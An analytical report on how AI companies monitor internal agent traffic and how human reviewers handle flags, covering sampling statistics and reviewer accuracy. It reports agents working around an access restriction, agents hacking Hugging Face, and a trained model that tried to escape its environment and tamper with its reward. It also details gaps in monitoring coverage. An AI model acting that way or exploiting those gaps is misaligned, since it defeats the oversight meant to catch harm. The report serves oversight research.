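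Pistillo and colleagues calculate that OpenAI sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions to people. That is at least ten times the share of transcripts that Anthropic's staff read. The number reaching people each week is nearly the same at both companies, so the difference in share comes from the totals. OpenAI counted tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, while Anthropic's figures imply at least 50 million transcripts of all kinds in one week. The companies don't seem to be counting the same thing, and OpenAI's figures are about six months older.

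The two companies differ more clearly in how much they scan. OpenAI's monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. Anthropic samples much of its traffic, at rates as low as 0.02%. A problem in Anthropic's lightly sampled traffic could escape both the monitor and the reviewers, whereas at OpenAI the monitor would normally at least have examined it.

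OpenAI offers one comparison with employee reports to show that its monitor works. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI admits that it can't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in real traffic.

Some alerts led to changes. In one case, an agent that received an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which reduced similar incidents but did not end them. This is better evidence of oversight than a count of alerts, because it shows somebody read the flag, understood the cause and acted on it.

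### What "30 minutes" refers to

OpenAI's disclosures contain two different, easily confused periods of 30 minutes. In the March figures, the automated monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end and then alerts the teams, but a person may not have read anything by then. Because the 30 minutes start only when the session ends, the monitor might not examine a harmful action at the start of a six-hour session until six and a half hours later.

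The other 30-minute limit applies to staff. Citing OpenAI's technical report on a later incident, Pistillo and colleagues explain that staff who receive an alert should either quickly establish that it is a false positive or pause the agent's activity within 30 minutes. If the monitor and the staff both used all their time, an agent could continue for an hour after the session that triggered the alert.

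This second period is an expectation, and OpenAI's staff do not always act that fast. In the incident described earlier, OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the run, which is five times as long, though the rule may not have applied yet.

The five-month totals date from March, and Pistillo and colleagues were still relying on them in November. By then OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The number of sessions has probably grown since March, and the number of alerts may have too.

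### What the companies leave out

Neither company reports what share of the flags that people read are correct, or how many of those flags reviewers escalate to someone who can act. These figures would help show whether the 50 or so weekly items are the right ones to read. The companies also don't report a backlog or an average time to first read. Anthropic's "almost always" within a week allows for exceptions, and OpenAI has described individual cases and an expectation for its staff.

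GovAI recommends that companies plant realistic synthetic attacks and report how many reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. These figures would be more useful than the number of transcripts read, which a company could double by adding easy cases to the queue without improving its results on realistic attacks.

For now, most published figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic has said that it plans to embed outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor measures such as these. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that such evaluators examine the review queue directly. They could check how many flagged transcripts the company discards before a reviewer sees them, and whether reviewers read the rest soon enough to prevent harm.

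Such checks can be expensive. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They studied the agents' behaviour using roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Their visit was planned for two days but lasted six, and running the AI models that helped with the analysis cost about $400,000. At 50 transcripts a week, Anthropic's reviewers would take half a year to read 1,300.

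| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the figures | April to September 2026 | March 2026; staff deadline published later |
| What the monitors scan | Most employees' internal traffic, at rates from 0.02% to 100% | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| Total volume | 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, by calculation | Tens of millions of sessions in five months |
| What they flag | About 100,000 transcripts a week | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many from tests; no total for lower levels |
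| What reaches people | About 50 transcripts a week, which staff read | The moderate alerts, about 46 a week |
| Share of flags that people read | About 0.05%, by calculation | Unknown without the number of lower-level alerts |
| Delay of the monitor | No figure | Within 30 minutes of the session's end |
| Delay of the human reader | "Almost always" within a week | No average; staff should clear the flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes |
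| Not disclosed in these figures | Backlog, average time to first read, number of reviewers, precision of the flags they read, number escalated | The same, and whether people read every alert they received |

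## How are the few items that people read chosen?

A team that can read 50 transcripts a week, or 1,440 flags a day as in the earlier example, has to choose which ones to read. It usually wants to catch as many harmful items as possible, but it also needs some idea of how many it is missing. That requires reading different items, because the ones that look most harmful are those the classifier already recognises, and they reveal little about its mistakes.

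### Highest score first

The obvious method is to sort items by the score that a classifier or AI model gives them and read from the top until time runs out. In the example, 20 reviewers read 1,440 flags a day in order of arrival and found about 13 of the 90 harmful items among each day's flags. If the scores ranked the flags perfectly, the reviewers would find all 90 by reading the same number. If the scores were unrelated to harm, they would again find about 13. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, and with a good one, no other method finds more harmful items per hour of reading.

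With this method, the number of reviewers in effect sets the threshold for a flag. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that operators choose how much harmless traffic a monitor may flag based on how much they can review, not on a target for precision. In the example, 1,440 readings a day allow a false positive rate of about 0.14% instead of 1%. The operator would raise the threshold until the rate fell to that level and accept the resulting recall. Some monitors can't meet a low review limit at any threshold, which could happen if a model scores items from 1 to 10 and gives thousands of harmless ones a 10.

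The same paper cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others in which people could audit 2% of an AI agent's sessions. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review about 0.0001% or less of agent activity at Anthropic, a share 20,000 times smaller. A monitor that does well when people can audit 2% of sessions may do much worse at Anthropic's rate.

Reviewers who read only the top-scoring items can't see what the classifier misses. Suppose users of the example's system find a new way to disguise harmful requests, and the classifier goes from missing ten harmful items a day to missing 10,000. The flags stay the same, so reviewers read the same items and calculate the same precision, while recall drops from 90% to less than 1%.

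Facebook had a version of this problem with hate speech. When it began publishing figures, its systems had found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed before users reported it. By 2021 the figure was over 97%. But the rate covers only posts that Facebook removed, and Facebook (2021) conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company therefore treats prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks its rules, as its most important measure.

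Recall has the same difficulty, because it depends on the total number of harmful items, including those nobody has found. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show how to estimate that total by multiplying prevalence by the number of posts, then calculate recall by dividing the number of violations caught by the estimate. To measure prevalence, reviewers must read items the classifier did not pick out.

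### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, whatever its score. Facebook (2019) described taking a sample of the content people saw and labeling how much of it shouldn't have been there, and compared this to testing air for nitrogen dioxide. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still does this, although its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would begin to help with the measurement.

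A random sample can turn up kinds of harm that no one thought to build a classifier for, but it is a slow way to find rare ones. If the 20 reviewers in the example ignored the flags and read 1,440 random interactions a day, they would find a harmful one about once a week.

Random sampling is more useful for checking the 989,911 interactions a day that the classifier did not flag. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of these, picked at random, and find nothing wrong. That is 14 days of work for one person, and it sounds reassuring. But if a share p of the items were harmful, the chance of drawing n clean ones in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that the sample leaves reasonably plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

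(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n random items contain no problems, the 95% upper bound on the rate of problems is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

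If reviewers find no problems in a sample of 1,000 items, the bound is 0.3%, so about 2,970 of the 989,911 items could still be missed cases each day. The classifier's recall would then be 3% rather than the 90% in the example, and reviewers couldn't tell which was true from the sample. To lower the bound to 100 missed cases, they would have to read about 29,700 items without finding a problem, which would take one person more than 400 working days.

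The bound is an upper limit and shouldn't be mistaken for an estimate. In the example, the bound is 2,970 missed cases, but the classifier misses only ten. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. These specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, which would also be useful for log reviewers. If only 50 of the 1,000 clean items were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish would be 6%.

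All this assumes that readers recognise every problem they see. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many clean transcripts are needed to rule out a problem rate of 5% or more. A perfect reader needs 59, one who catches 80% of problems needs about 75, and one who catches half needs about 120. If the reader of the 1,000 clean items catches 80% of problems, there could still be as many as about 3,700 missed cases.

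Even so, a small random share is worth having because it can reveal large blind spots in the classifier, although it is of little use for finding small ones. Suppose one of the 20 reviewers stops reading flags and reads 72 random unflagged items a day. If the others take flags in order of arrival, the number of harmful items the team finds falls by less than one a day. If the classifier started missing 5,000 harmful items a day, this reviewer would come across one about every three days. If it missed ten a day, the average wait would be nearly four years.

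Anthropic reports that its staff spent tens of hours checking its scoring models, partly with random transcripts, and did not see many important misses. At five minutes per transcript, they would have read a few hundred. Even 300 random transcripts with no misses would not rule out a miss in 1% of sessions.

### Different rates for different risk groups

Most teams have some idea of where trouble is likely, so they divide the traffic into groups and sample the riskier ones more heavily. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give the example of mental health crises, which might make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations but matter far more than that share suggests, and recommend sampling them at a higher rate. They also single out transcripts whose scores fall close to the threshold and tasks that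 an agent finished in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that it found a shortcut.

The chance that sampling touches a particular event depends on the rate and on how many separate units contain evidence of it. If the rate is s, each unit escapes with probability 1 − s. All k units escape with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of sampling at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

Here are the results for the four rates that Anthropic uses on parts of its internal traffic.

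| Sampling rate (s) | 1 unit | 7 units | 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 63% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.14% | 10% |

A company's chance of examining a problem depends heavily on whether it samples whole sessions or single steps. Take an agent session of 500 steps in lightly monitored traffic. If the company samples 0.2% of sessions, it has a 0.2% chance of examining this one. If it samples 0.2% of steps, it has a 63% chance of examining at least one step from the session. But only the steps that show the problem count. If the agent deletes a backup and covers its tracks in seven of the 500 steps, the chance of sampling at least one of those seven is 1.4%.

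A monitor that also receives the earlier part of the session with each step does better, because any later step can expose the deletion, but it has more text to search. On one difficult set of test attacks, Anthropic's monitor caught 87%. It caught 63% when researchers put 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless material before each attack, and 32% when they added another 200,000 afterwards. Anthropic considers that last test less like its own system, which runs the monitor many times in a single session.

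At Anthropic, sampling only decides what the automated monitor examines. People then read about one in 2,000 of the transcripts it flags. Suppose the monitor flagged the 500-step session whenever it sampled any step, and staff picked flagged transcripts at random. The session would have a 63% chance of being sampled but a 0.03% chance of being read. Staff don't pick at random, so the real chance depends on how the later filters rank the session.

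Setting a separate review rate for each group saves only a modest amount of human work when the aim is to estimate an average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers having an AI model rate items and people rate a sample of them. In one calculation with two groups of 500, people needed to rate 33 items from one group and 61 from the other. Separate rates cut the human work by up to 12.9% compared with a single rate, and the largest savings came when the model's ratings were much more informative in one group than in the other. The method is more useful when violations are rare. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that sampling by classifier score made it practical to estimate recall, which can take an extremely large amount of human review with a simple random sample.

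The groups are based on a guess about where harm will occur. Traffic judged low-risk gets little attention, so an AI agent or a person who knew the rates could misbehave there. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the system's coverage. When staff asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the system's main weaknesses, the models did not name them. Anthropic therefore treats the gaps as something like a fixed loss of recall. That is sensible for a model that doesn't know about the gaps, but would not be if the details leaked.

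### Weighting by the inverse of the sampling rate

A team that samples groups at different rates can't simply add up what it finds. Suppose an operator has 500 high-scoring items and 50,000 low-scoring ones. Reviewers read all of the high-scoring items and 1% of the low-scoring ones.

| Group | Items | Read | Problems found | Weight | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 | 500 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
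| Low scores | 50,000 | 500 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Reviewers found 100 problems among the high-scoring items and two among the low-scoring ones. Each low-scoring item had a one in 100 chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 100, the inverse of the sampling rate. The two problems become an estimated 200, which brings the total to 300 and the classifier's recall to about 33%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 98%.

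The method works because an item with a 1% chance of selection appears in one sample out of 100 on average and counts 100 times when it does, so its average count over many samples is one. An estimate from a single sample can still be far from the true value. If reviewers had found one low-scoring problem instead of two, the recall estimate would have been 50%, and with three it would have been 25%. An item with no chance of selection can't be given a weight, so a team that reads only the top scores can't estimate what it misses.

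Mohl and colleagues show how large the correction can be. They built AI scanners to find flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. One flaw was an unclear answer format, which can cause a test to mark correct answers wrong. The scanner for this flaw, running on GPT-5.4, examined 895 transcripts, and people then read 163 of them, some flagged and some not. They confirmed the flaw in 20, of which the scanner had flagged 14, a recall of 70% before weighting. Flagged transcripts were heavily over-represented among those people read, and weighting to correct for this lowered the estimate to 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 51%.

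The interval is wide because there were so few confirmed cases. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 but could not find that many, even with a sample designed to contain more of them. Their readers could also see the scanner's verdicts while grading, which may have influenced their grades. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding such verdicts from the people who check them.

Very small sampling rates create another problem, because an item drawn at such a rate gets a very large weight and can dominate the estimate. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which concerns AI models that label administrative records, tests several designs for a fixed number of human readings. One design spreads half of the selection probability evenly over all the items. Each item's chance of selection is then at least half of what it would be in a simple random sample, so its weight is at most twice as large.

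Pinterest uses a similar idea every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company selects posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection, and posts with no score get a typical one. The score affects only which posts are selected. An AI model then labels each selected post against the written policy, and the estimate weights each post by the inverse of its selection probability. If the risk scores get worse, the margin of error tends to widen, but the estimate doesn't become biased.

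Pinterest's system also shows how false alarms distort estimates of rare harm. If 0.1% of views break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones as violations, about half of the violations it reports aren't real. The problem is worse for the unflagged traffic in the earlier example. A reader who misjudged one harmless item in 1,000 would, over all 989,911 items, report about 990 false violations and at most ten real ones. Any problem found in a random sample of unflagged items therefore needs a second check before anyone multiplies it by its weight. When Pinterest's figures jump, the company labels the same posts again and sends the most influential ones to human experts.

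### Grouping similar cases

Reviewers who read flags one at a time may see the same harmless request hundreds of times. They can instead group similar items and read an example from each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this grouping. A model first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software converts these notes into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for notes that have similar meanings, and uses them to group similar conversations into clusters. A model then titles and summarises each cluster from a sample of its conversations, and arranges the clusters into broader categories. Analysts browse the result and can open a suspicious cluster for closer review.

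Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial chats with known topics to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so the million daily interactions in the example would cost about $490 a day to process, far less than paying people to read them.

Clusters of similar conversations can reveal abuse that isn't visible in any single one. Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. It found another network because the accounts all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

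Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and staff compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. This method finds whole categories of mistakes with little effort, but it assumes that Claude's ratings are correct, so it won't reveal problems that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

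The Clio paper warns that the tool isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Reading one example per cluster has the same weakness. If a cluster of 1,000 requests about household chemicals includes ten from people who want to poison someone, a randomly chosen example has a 1% chance of being one of the ten. A reviewer who dismisses the cluster after reading a harmless example will miss all ten.

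### Layered summaries

With layered summaries, people read a model's account of many sessions before they read any of the sessions themselves. Anthropic calls this method hierarchical summarization and used it alongside ordinary classifiers in October 2024, when it launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer. People need to see the wider pattern to tell whether a request to click a button came from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

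*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the procedure. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred, noting what the user wanted and any real-world effects. It then writes a report on the overall pattern across hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites specific interactions as evidence. The harm levels determine which reports staff read. A reviewer who agrees that a report suggests a violation then opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions.

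The system can catch harm nobody listed in advance because the model's instructions include flagging anything plainly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions did not specifically cover. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Even at these rates, a report built from 300 summaries would draw on about 12 that were not accurate enough and six that left out too much. According to Sumers and colleagues, the quality of the reports is harder to measure because they contain more inference. A user might also write text to mislead the summariser, and Anthropic keeps the summariser's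 exact instructions secret to make such attacks harder.

Anthropic now uses layered summaries to decide which flags on its own agents reach a researcher. To test this stage for one of its two monitors, it placed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise among a day's traffic, and the summaries passed on four. With only five transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic thinks the two mass deletions that never reached a person were filtered out at this stage because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. If so, the monitor had flagged the deletions, but the flags went unread because of the priorities people had set for the summaries.

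The random sample in the computer-use procedure would not have caught this. Reviewers drew it only after a report looked suspicious, so they could use it to find exaggeration in that report but not omissions in reports that looked harmless. To find those omissions, someone would have to pick a few low-ranked reports at random each week and read the original sessions behind them.

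## How well do reviewers judge the flags they read?

A reviewer can read a flag and wrongly dismiss it. Any harm then continues as if nobody had looked, but the company records the flag as reviewed. Coinbase, for instance, had to redo many of the reviews that had cleared its backlog.

Accuracy is also easy to overstate. In the earlier example, only 0.9% of flags point to a real problem, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.1% of the time. The useful figure is the share of true flags that reviewers recognise, which can only be calculated if someone knows which flags are true. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes this figure, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and from older kinds of review, such as reviews of hospital alerts and car complaints.

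### How long a transcript takes to read

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the most detailed timings for reviewing AI agent transcripts. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through 148 transcripts step by step and recorded the place, type and seriousness of every error. On average, they spent 30 minutes on a transcript of an agent researching a question and 40 minutes on one of an agent fixing a software bug. Rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The annotators did not check facts outside the transcript, which would have taken longer.

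In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025), three experts examined 184 failures by teams of AI agents and named the agent and step responsible for each. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts already knew each run had failed, whereas someone reading a flag has to find out whether anything went wrong.

Reading Anthropic's 50 weekly transcripts would take 25 to 33 hours at 30 to 40 minutes each, compared with about four hours at the five minutes assumed earlier.

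Even half an hour is too short to read everything. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a collection of 1,243 failed transcripts from AI search agents, the median transcript is 39,400 tokens long, and one in ten exceeds 152,000. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, the median transcript takes about two hours to read, so reviewers must skim or get help from software. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, says that thorough human review of a single transcript is often feasible only with AI assistance.

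### How often readers find the fault

People agree fairly well on whether an agent completed its task. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI labelled the work of three agents that operate computers. Two students working independently gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent.

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that an earlier project's annotators had marked as successful, and judged eight of them failures. In one of the eight, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot, an error that a quick reader could easily miss.

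Finding where a run went wrong is harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured agreement among three experienced annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused a failure and 0.64 on which step. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) offers a more direct test. The researchers restarted failed runs from different points and measured how often the agent could still succeed. If a step caused the failure, the chance of success should drop there. It did not drop at five of the ten human-labeled steps they tested. The sample is small and one person made all the labels, but the result suggests that an experienced reader can give a plausible explanation of a failure and be wrong.

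Deshpande and colleagues report better results. When they re-checked 63 transcripts, they changed the labels on only about 5% of steps, which they take as a sign of high agreement. However, only 29% of all steps contained an error, so the changes could amount to nearly a fifth of the error labels. Even after this re-check, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) identifies cases in which an annotator's explanation contradicts the text the annotator marked. Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentCompass* that their software found errors the annotators had missed, though their company sells it.

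### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have studied alert fatigue far longer than AI companies have. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from handling many alerts, most of them false. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, allergies and doses, and doctors can usually override the warnings. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, doctors in different health systems overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were judged clinically insignificant in a later review.

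An override isn't necessarily a mistake. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a doctor with perfect judgment would override 92%, which is above the median of these override rates. Doctors may also override an alert and still act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* followed 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6%, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, check the patient's chart or talk to the patient first.

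Better evidence of fatigue would show that people's judgment gets worse as alerts increase. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, cites a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts and surveyed them only once. The nurses with more alerts may simply have worked on busier wards.

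Override rates also vary by setting. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Emergency doctors overrode three of 75 alerts, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 523 of 1,008. A company that measured its reviewers' accuracy on one team or one type of flag could therefore badly misjudge their accuracy on another.

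Staff responses also vary greatly by alert level. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives figures from a hospital whose software sorts alerts into three levels.

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

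This was not an experiment, and the hospital reserved the higher alert levels for more serious problems, so the level alone can't explain the whole difference. Still, reminders, which are much like flags that no one has to act on, made up 42% of all alerts and changed almost nothing.

### Missing problems because they are rare

People also miss things they rarely see. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people search images for a target such as a weapon in a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiments, in which researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

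Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separately measured how well people could tell targets from other objects and how much evidence people wanted before reporting one. When targets were rare, people's ability did not reliably change, but they wanted more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The shift was not reliably smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

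Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and concluded that people missed rare targets mainly because their minds had wandered. Breaks might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but a reviewer who has come to expect false alarms needs a reason to expect real problems.

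Reading a transcript is different from searching an image, and few of these experiments used targets as rare as the true flags in the example. If the 30% miss rate still applied, the 141 reviewers who open every flag would recognise only 63 of the 90 harmful items each day.

This gives a second-stage filter an advantage that the earlier arithmetic left out. By removing most false flags, the filter in the example raises the share of true flags from 0.9% to 14%, which should make reviewers more willing to believe the flags they read. It passes on 81 harmful items, so reviewers would recognise more than 63 if they missed fewer than 22%. A filter could therefore increase the number of true flags that people recognise, even though it discards some. This is far from certain, because true flags would still be fairly rare at 14%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*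 notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of searches or fewer.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers usually have some other information to go on, such as a severity score, a passed test or the agent's own account of what it did, and any of these can discourage them from checking further. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

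Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested that second assumption in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of 36 participants used an AI coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a hidden error that passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants caught only 28 of 71 hidden errors (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

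Better programmers caught more of the hidden errors. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants were more careful after a failed check, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, the true gap could be much smaller. But if flag reviewers behave similarly, finding one true flag would do little to keep them attentive through a run of false ones.

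These participants were working with the agent, so they had less reason to be suspicious than someone who opens a flagged transcript. The usual danger for a reviewer is being reassured by a label. If the second-stage filter labels a flag as low risk, the reviewer may treat that label the way participants treated a passed check.

### Time pressure

In the same experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the difference is probably the time they spent fixing the error, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others catch it. Evidence from visual search is also mixed. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits did not reliably change how much the rarity of targets affected people.

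The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) screens drivers' complaints for defects that might require a recall, and its first screener had only seconds for each one. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that a single employee did the first screening of every complaint. In 2014 there were nearly 78,000, or about 330 per working day, and the screener spent roughly half of each day on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that left at most 44 seconds per complaint. The screener sent about 10% to eight advanced screeners and set the rest aside.

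The advanced screeners had much more time, since each received only about four complaints a day, but their work was also poor. NHTSA's internal audit found that about half of the complaints they annotated had incorrect notes or lacked critical information. Three screeners who handled air bag incidents had no training in air bags. Staff told the inspector general that they received little feedback on the quality of their work.

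In the most serious failure, the reviewers had read the warning. General Motors had sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, shutting off the engine and disabling the air bags. In 2007 two NHTSA employees reviewed documents on a fatal crash, including a report in which a state trooper identified the switch as a possible reason the air bags had not deployed. Neither noted the connection. One of them, an air bag investigator, recorded that the car's power had been in "accessory" mode, a key sign of the defect, but blamed the air bags' failure to deploy on the long delay between the car's first and final impacts. NHTSA officials later said they had been unsure at the time when the air bags were supposed to deploy. General Motors began recalling the cars in 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. Knowing how the air bags worked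 would probably have helped these two reviewers more than extra time.

NHTSA's defect and recall divisions grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, according to a follow-up audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). In 2019, 43% of 75,267 complaints needed further substantive review, compared with the 10% that the lone screener had forwarded. The two audits may not define review in the same way, but the gap suggests that the screener set aside many complaints that deserved another look. Despite the added staff, 26 of the 27 investigations in the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019 missed their time targets. The office also had not given 41% of its records a priority score, including some that alleged fires and fuel leaks.

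### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic has described a similar problem in its own review of training environments, where a flawed task can teach a model to cheat. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of this, including that the model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

By the spring, automated monitors were checking every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide on each one the monitors flagged. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the teams that owned the environments tested and repaired them. During the freeze,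 Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It reinstated them only after they had been fixed and recertified.

Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed as false positives, or why. More than one environment in ten had a problem, so the rarity of real problems seems a weaker explanation than it would be in a queue where fewer than 1% of flags are true. Workload, or a habit of distrusting the monitors, may be more likely.

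An experiment by Anthropic shows why such dismissals matter. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Training on 80 flawed environments is much more extreme than including a few by mistake, but Anthropic suspects that gaps in its quality control may have contributed to real incidents.

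Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to improve the monitors' precision. It probably needs to do both, because stricter criteria are likely to slow each decision, and a team that is already behind would fall further behind unless it had fewer false flags to read.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Feedback on missed cases has the best support, but its form matters. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the experiment. Participants caught 28% of hidden errors in the first half and 51% in the second. Everyone received the results, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Participants remained just as confident when they were wrong.

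Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes older experiments that tried seven remedies. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts of searches with many targets and giving feedback only during those bursts. That remedy also increased false alarms.

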